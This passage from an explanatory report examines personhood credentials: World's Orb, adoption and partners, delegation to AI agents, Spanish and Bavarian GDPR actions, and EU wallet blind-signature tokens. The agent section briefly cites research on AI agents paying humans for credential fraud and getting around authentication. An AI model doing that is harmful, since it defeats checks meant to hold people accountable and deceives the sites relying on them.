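- Longfellow, a type of zero-knowledge proof specified for the EU's digital identity wallet, builds on ECDSA, a signature scheme that uses elliptic curves.

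Other systems that use zero-knowledge proofs may be exposed, depending on the type of proof. Many of the compact proofs called zk-SNARKs use elliptic curves, while zk-STARKs use hash functions.

In Ana's town poll, an attacker who could work out private keys from the published public keys could vote as any of the 8,000 residents. The attacker could also calculate every resident's nullifier and look up how each of them had voted in earlier polls. Issuing new keys would stop the false votes but would not make the old votes secret again. Designers can no longer assume that AI cannot break cryptography, so they have to consider which algorithms a system uses, how quickly the issuer can replace them, and what old records would reveal if an algorithm failed.

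### Access, free expression and power

About 850 million people have no official identification, according to a World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite. A site that accepts only credentials based on government documents shuts these people out. An issuer that uses biometrics or vouching could enroll them, but this helps only if the site accepts that issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest that exclusion is less likely if sites require the credential only for additional features. They add that the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity for online transactions might find a personhood credential easier to get.

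Free expression could suffer even if the cryptography works. People may not believe that their posts are untraceable, and readers may dismiss anyone who posts without a credential. A hostile government could exploit that distrust by denying credentials to its critics. South adds that traveling to an enrollment office is dangerous in some places. The credential also doesn't stop other forms of tracking, so a site might still recognize a visitor by their browser.

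Personhood credentials would give issuers power over who can take part online and give large websites power over which issuers matter. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and democratic oversight. Websites would also gain power over their users. Someone suspended for breaking a rule by accident can often open a new account today, but a suspension tied to a credential would be much harder to escape.

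The system also has to withstand dishonest participants. An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, a danger Buterin had raised about the Orb. A site could also trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending that their credentials need renewal.

### From proof of humanity to proof of citizenship

The Canadian writer Stephen Downes thinks that personhood credentials would probably work but would almost certainly be abused. He argues that once people verify in person that they are human, it is a tiny step to verifying that they are adults, then citizens, then members of a political party. In 2025, a participant on the developers' mailing list described age checks as a first step toward such further demands, and Daniel Hardman (2025) replied that this was the main concern about the paper.

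Going from proof of personhood to proof of other attributes is a small technical step. Adler and colleagues present their proposal as part of a wider effort to build anonymous credentials, and give proof of being over 18 as another example. A site that receives such a proof need not learn the user's name, but it can still exclude people who lack the required attribute. A site that demands anonymous proof of citizenship, for example, excludes every foreigner.

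Whether the step would follow depends on law and politics, and the critics offer more prediction than evidence. India's experience suggests that the risk is real and that courts can contain it. Adler and colleagues cite an Indian Supreme Court ruling that banks may not require details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. They leave open whether similar limits should apply to government-issued personhood credentials.

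In a 2024 reply to the paper, Hardman also objected to the word "personhood". Hardman argued that being a person means belonging to the set of human beings, and that a criminal with a hundred fake passports still belongs to it. A rule of one credential per person is about telling individuals apart, which is a matter of identity, so Hardman would call the proposal a "human identity credential". The name matters because a person refused a "personhood" credential might seem to have been declared not human. Hardman later warned against leaving that judgment largely to governments, given how their bureaucracies already treat refugees and immigrants.

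Hardman proposes instead that people issue credentials to one another whenever they meet, so that a passenger might collect one from a flight attendant. Software would then look for a chain of trusted acquaintances between two strangers. No institution would be involved, and no one would need a passport. The scheme offers evidence that a user is human, but it does little against a Sybil attack, because each person would hold thousands of credentials and a site could not use them to count people.

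### What potential users preferred

Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma of Pennsylvania State University interviewed 23 people in October 2024 to test how the idea appeals to ordinary users, and reported the results in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025). Ten participants lived in the US, twelve in the EU or UK and one in New Zealand. They watched a video about personhood credentials, discussed six possible uses, such as banking and social media, and sketched their own designs.

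Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by nonprofits, and generally preferred government documents as the basis for a credential. Preferences differed for social media, where one participant refused to use a government credential because it would add "another layer of surveillance", and some considered private companies acceptable. Many worried about concentrated power and about risks they could not assess. One woman said she would rather stay with email because she knew what information it involved, and she also found it impractical to travel to an Orb.

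Three participants favored a single issuer, mostly for simplicity, and three wanted several. One of those who wanted several imagined that all issuers would hold synchronized copies of everyone's documents, so that each could notice if another misused them. Adler and colleagues want several issuers for nearly the opposite reason, to let people choose whom to trust with their data. Some participants also asked for regular face or fingerprint scans to stop people from sharing credentials, which would require collecting more personal data.

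The sample is too small to show what the public thinks, and it was unusually well educated, with 87% holding at least a bachelor's degree and 65% having a background in technology. All participants already used services that verified them, so the study reveals little about people without documents. But even this group had trouble judging what the privacy guarantees were worth, which suggests that a system could meet both of Adler and colleagues' requirements and still fail to reassure its users.

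## 2025 to 2026: Adoption, AI agents and regulators

World's largest user figures include people who have never been scanned by an Orb. In April 2025 the project reported 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million holders had verified at an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. Delphi Digital's *World Update 2 Months Later* (2025) puts the app at 30.9 million users by late July, still about two for every verified person.

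World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. The total grew by about 180,000 a week between mid-May and late July, and Delphi Digital projected that it would be more than 18 million by the end of the year. In April 2026, however, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* put the total at 17.9 million, which implies average growth of roughly 90,000 a week since July. At that rate, World would need about 200 years to reach its goal of a billion users.

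In its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Full Stack*, Tools for Humanity gives a total of 17 million and claims more than 350,000 verifications a week. The weekly figure either describes a short peak or includes something other than new people, such as repeat checks.

The same advertisement says people in 160 countries have verified. Some may have verified while traveling, so fewer countries may have an Orb. In October 2026 World made its app available for download in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the "Proof of Human" credential still requires an Orb. Only about 1.1 million verified users live in North America, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Axios cites. In April World planned to add Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, which does little for people far from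 those cities.

### What the partners use it for

World has announced many partners, but they are at very different stages:

| Organization or product | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Show that a real person is behind a profile | Pilot in Japan, extension to the US in April 2026 |
| Zoom | Badge for verified people on video calls | Announcement in October 2026 |
| VanEck | Verify employees at an Orb in the office | Test in April 2026, announcement of adoption in October |
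| Bain Capital | Keep out bots and deepfakes | Announcement of adoption in October 2026 |
| Okta and Vercel | Check that a human approved an AI system's action | Tools in development in April 2026 |
| Concert Kit, World's own tool | Reserve tickets for verified humans | Launch plan in April 2026 |
| Docusign | No specific use reported | On a list of integrations in July 2026 |

Tinder's rollout is the best evidence of consumer use because the company ran a pilot before expanding. The October announcements show that companies have chosen World ID, but not how many people use it.

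The Zoom feature also applies proof of personhood to video calls, rather than to the polls and giveaways that motivated it. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that a verified participant uses a phone camera and an app, which checks them against the encrypted record from the Orb. A blue badge then appears on screen. Companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls.

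This check compares one person with one record, as unlocking a phone does. It could expose a deepfake of a finance director who asks for a transfer. It doesn't depend on uniqueness, because it would work just as well if the director had a second World ID. The badge is also supposed to confirm that participants are who they claim to be. Registering with the Orb doesn't require a name, so the employer presumably has to link each World ID to an employee. Ticket sales are closer to the original idea, because a limit of two tickets per person works only if nobody can register twice.

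Some of the organizations promoting World also have money in it. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling WLD, the project's cryptocurrency, to investors who cannot resell it for 12 months. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, names Pantera Capital as the lead investor and lists Bain Capital Crypto among the others. Bain Capital decided to adopt World ID three months later, but because of this investment, its decision is weaker evidence of demand than one by a company with no stake.

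### When an AI agent uses the credential

In delegation, a verified person lets an AI agent act under that person's credential. Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy a concert ticket from a site that sells one per person:

1. Ana tells the agent which concert she wants, how much it may spend and when the permission ends.
2. The agent contacts the ticket site, which asks for proof that a unique human stands behind the request.
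3. Ana's phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier for that site.
4. The site checks the proof and finds that nobody has bought a ticket with this nullifier.
5. Before taking payment, the site can ask Ana to approve the purchase on her phone.
6. The site records the nullifier, so neither Ana nor another of her agents can buy a second ticket.

Okta and Vercel are working on the kind of approval described in step 5. By October 2026, World itself had only outlined possible checks for agents, according to EconoTimes.

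Without step 5, the proof shows that a human is accountable for the agent, but not that a human is present. That accountability is limited. The site can block Ana by refusing her nullifier, but unlinkability prevents it from finding out who she is, so it can't bill her for damage or report her by name. Even with step 5, the site learns only that somebody with access to Ana's phone pressed a button.

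The site can still limit how many accounts or tickets each credential gets, and how fast an agent may send requests. Porcelli gives a formula for sites that let visitors open several sessions:

pages per person ≤ *N* × *R* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of sessions a person can open in a period, *R* is the number of pages the site allows per minute and *T* is the length of a session in minutes. With 200 one-hour sessions and ten pages a minute, one person's agent could fetch 120,000 pages. The site chooses *R* and *T*, but *N* depends on the issuers' quotas. To prevent bulk copying, the site therefore has to keep its sessions short or its page limit low.

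However, the site can no longer tell whether Ana is reading the pages, has forgotten that the agent is running, or has had her credential stolen. It also can't tell whether a thousand agents serve a thousand people or one operator who has rented a thousand credentials. Porcelli cites Mehta's research on a marketplace where AI agents offer to pay human workers. The tasks include credential fraud and getting around authentication, at a median of $25. An agent with no person behind it might therefore be able to hire someone to get it past authentication.

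A service that needs more accountability can ask for identification. Porcelli describes extensions to existing login standards that let a person authorize an agent and restrict what it may do, and Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which automated programs sign their requests. These methods reveal to the service who operates the program or on whose behalf it acts, which removes the anonymity that proof of personhood was meant to protect. That loss may be acceptable to a bank but probably not to a forum for whistleblowers.

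### Spain and Bavaria act against World

European regulators have examined World under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On March 6, 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting personal data in the country and to block the data it already held. The AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cites complaints that the company gave people too little information, collected children's data and did not let people withdraw consent.

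The company's European base is in Germany, so the Bavarian authority, BayLDA, led the case. Spain's authority, the AEPD, relied on Article 66(1) of the GDPR, which allows another national authority to act for up to three months in exceptional circumstances. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision* reports that World's data protection officer accused the AEPD of circumventing GDPR procedures and making misleading claims. According to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*, Spain's National Court upheld the ban because it considered data protection more important than the company's private interest. The company then agreed to stay out of the country for the time being.

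BayLDA announced its own decision on December 19, 2024, after an investigation of 20 months. The full text, BayLDA (2025), reprimands the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes unencrypted from July 2023 to May 2024, in breach of the GDPR's security rules. It also orders the Foundation to:

- erase the iris codes, and the shares used in the multi-party computation, that it collected through its European subsidiary between July 24, 2023 and December 13, 2024;
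- obtain explicit consent before storing such data and comparing it with new users' data;
- give users a way to have their data erased;
- stop the comparisons until it meets the requirements on consent and erasure.

If the Foundation ignored every order, it would owe €440,000 in penalty payments, less than 1% of what it raised in July 2026, though BayLDA can also impose fines. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes definitive. The company told BayLDA that it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), so the deadlines depend on the appeal.

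In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it planned to return to Spain in February with a location in Barcelona. The AEPD issued a formal warning on February 13 under Article 58(2)(a), which covers planned processing that might break the law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) points out that such a warning is neither a fine nor a finding of a violation. Three days later the AEPD said the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

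Civil-liberties groups have pressed for similar action elsewhere. In October 2025 the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works wrote to its national regulator, asking it to examine whether it could use the same emergency power as Spain (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin*, 2025).

### Is an iris code biometric data?

Much of the dispute depends on this question, because the GDPR restricts the processing of biometric data for unique identification. The Worldcoin Foundation told BayLDA that its iris codes fall outside this rule. It argued that the codes are not linked to names, that nobody else has the Orb's cameras or its algorithm, and that the system checks only whether someone is a unique person, not who they are. It said it treated the codes as personal data only as a precaution.

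AEPD (2026) considers that the codes appear to be biometric data, since the company produces them from iris images to verify that a person is unique and has not registered before. This seems the stronger reading, because the purpose of the comparison is to single out one person from 18 million, and the system can do that without a name.

World also argues that its technology has changed. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said the Bavarian decision concerned a discontinued database, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. His point answers the reprimand, but BayLDA's orders also cover the split data that replaced the database. The orders do not cover the revised multi-party system of 2025, which Tools for Humanity says anonymizes data once it leaves the Orb.

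Tools for Humanity also says users now have direct control over their biometric data because it stays on their phones. The AEPD replies that "your device" seems in practice to mean the company's app, over which the company keeps some control. The agency also wants an assessment of whether a less intrusive method, possibly one without biometrics, would work equally well.

Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary says that since October 2025 it has been solely responsible for Orb data from users in Spain, and that the Foundation no longer processes data. BayLDA addressed its orders to the Foundation.

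### Payment, deletion and children

The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, which is doubtful if they need the money they get for it. World has given tokens to people who verify, and Biometric Update cited a TechCrunch report that this incentive might become a problem in the Bavarian case. The Foundation stressed to BayLDA that the project is voluntary. For Spain, the company proposed replacing tokens with benefits such as digital subscriptions. People would still receive something for an iris scan, though it would be less like cash.

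Deleting a user's data creates a harder problem, because the system can no longer tell whether that person has enrolled before. A user could enroll, vote, have the data erased, enroll again with a new key and vote a second time. The Foundation warned that relying on consent, which users can withdraw, would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID.

That goes too far for some uses. A poll could accept only keys that were on the list when voting began, so a person who enrolled again during the poll would gain nothing. But a suspended user could erase the old record and come back with a new nullifier, unless the site stopped admitting newcomers. BayLDA nevertheless insists on erasure, and its president, Michael Will, said all users who had provided iris data would be able to enforce their right to erasure.

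After the Spanish ban, the company introduced in-person age checks and a way to delete iris codes. BayLDA left complaints about minors to separate proceedings. In 2026 the AEPD again told the company to ensure that its age checks comply with the GDPR. A reliable age check may require an identity document, but part of the Orb's appeal is that it can verify people who have none.

### A government wallet instead of an Orb

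Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* would rely on an enrollment process that governments already run instead of creating a new one. An EU regulation requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet. The wallet contains a signed set of identification data that must be unique to one person within that country. A European Commission discussion paper accepts that proving possession of this data would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as there is a limit on reuse.

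If every website asked the wallet directly, each would have to register under EU rules, and sites could recognize the same credential when they compared records. Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites:

1. The issuer asks the wallet for the identification data without any attributes such as name or age. It also receives a pseudonym, which the wallet generates for this issuer.
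2. The issuer checks that the data is valid and has not been revoked.
3. The user's browser creates a limited number of random tokens and disguises them. The issuer signs them without seeing them.
4. The browser removes the disguise and stores the signed tokens.
5. When a site asks for proof, the browser spends one token. The site checks the signature, confirms that it has not seen the token before and opens a session.

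The disguise relies on the arithmetic of RSA signatures. In a simplified form, the issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to one power and then the other gives back the original. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large public number. The browser multiplies its token *t* by a random number *r* raised to the power *e*:

browser sends: *t* × *r*ᵉ

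issuer returns: (*t* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *t*ᵈ × *r*

browser divides by *r*: *t*ᵈ

The result is a valid signature on *t*, although the issuer never saw *t*. If the issuer and a site later pool their records, they can't use the signature to identify who received the token. They might still guess from the timing if someone collects tokens just before a visit, so the browser collects them in advance.

Websites in US states that require age checks show what can happen without such an intermediary. Porcelli cites a study in which one provider served more than 60% of the sites that verify age. It often required face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site the user wanted to visit.

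### Why the limit does not yet hold

As with personhood credentials from several issuers, a person can combine the quotas of all the issuers a site accepts. If two issuers give each person 200 and 300 tokens per period, one person can appear as up to 500 visitors to the site in that period. The quotas have to be this large because the tokens also cover the person's visits to every other site. A limit of 500 may be enough to slow down a crawler, but it could let one person cast 500 votes in a poll. A secure poll would need a quota of one per site, which requires a different kind of proof.

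Users can get around even the generous limit with current wallets. The limit assumes honest issuers and one pseudonym per person at each issuer, but the wallet specifications let a user hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer, or delete one and create another. Each new pseudonym gets a new quota, so someone who uses ten at an issuer with a quota of 200 gets 2,000 tokens. A device can also hold more than one wallet.

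Instead, the issuer could count how often it sees the same identification data. That would work only while the data remains recognizable, a privacy weakness that wallet designers hope to remove by issuing single-use copies. The proper solution is a pseudonym that the wallet limits to one per person. The wallet's technical framework still requires this, but the current design doesn't support it.

The state would keep considerable power. If it ran the issuer or obtained the issuer's records, it could see who collects tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit. It could also stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identification data, though tokens already on their phone would work until the issuer's signing key expired. More advanced proofs could hide who enrolls, but the state could still revoke identification data.

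Member states have to provide the wallets by the end of December 2026, and the registration rules for issuers apply from December 24. When Porcelli last revised the proposal on October 31, the identity part still depended on both. The EU's reference wallet app did not have zero-knowledge proofs enabled, and the published version of the leading method still revealed at least one attribute. Wallets delivered on time would therefore make the token system possible, but would not securely prevent one person from passing as several visitors. People without the identification data or a suitable device, including residents of non-EU countries, still could not use the system.
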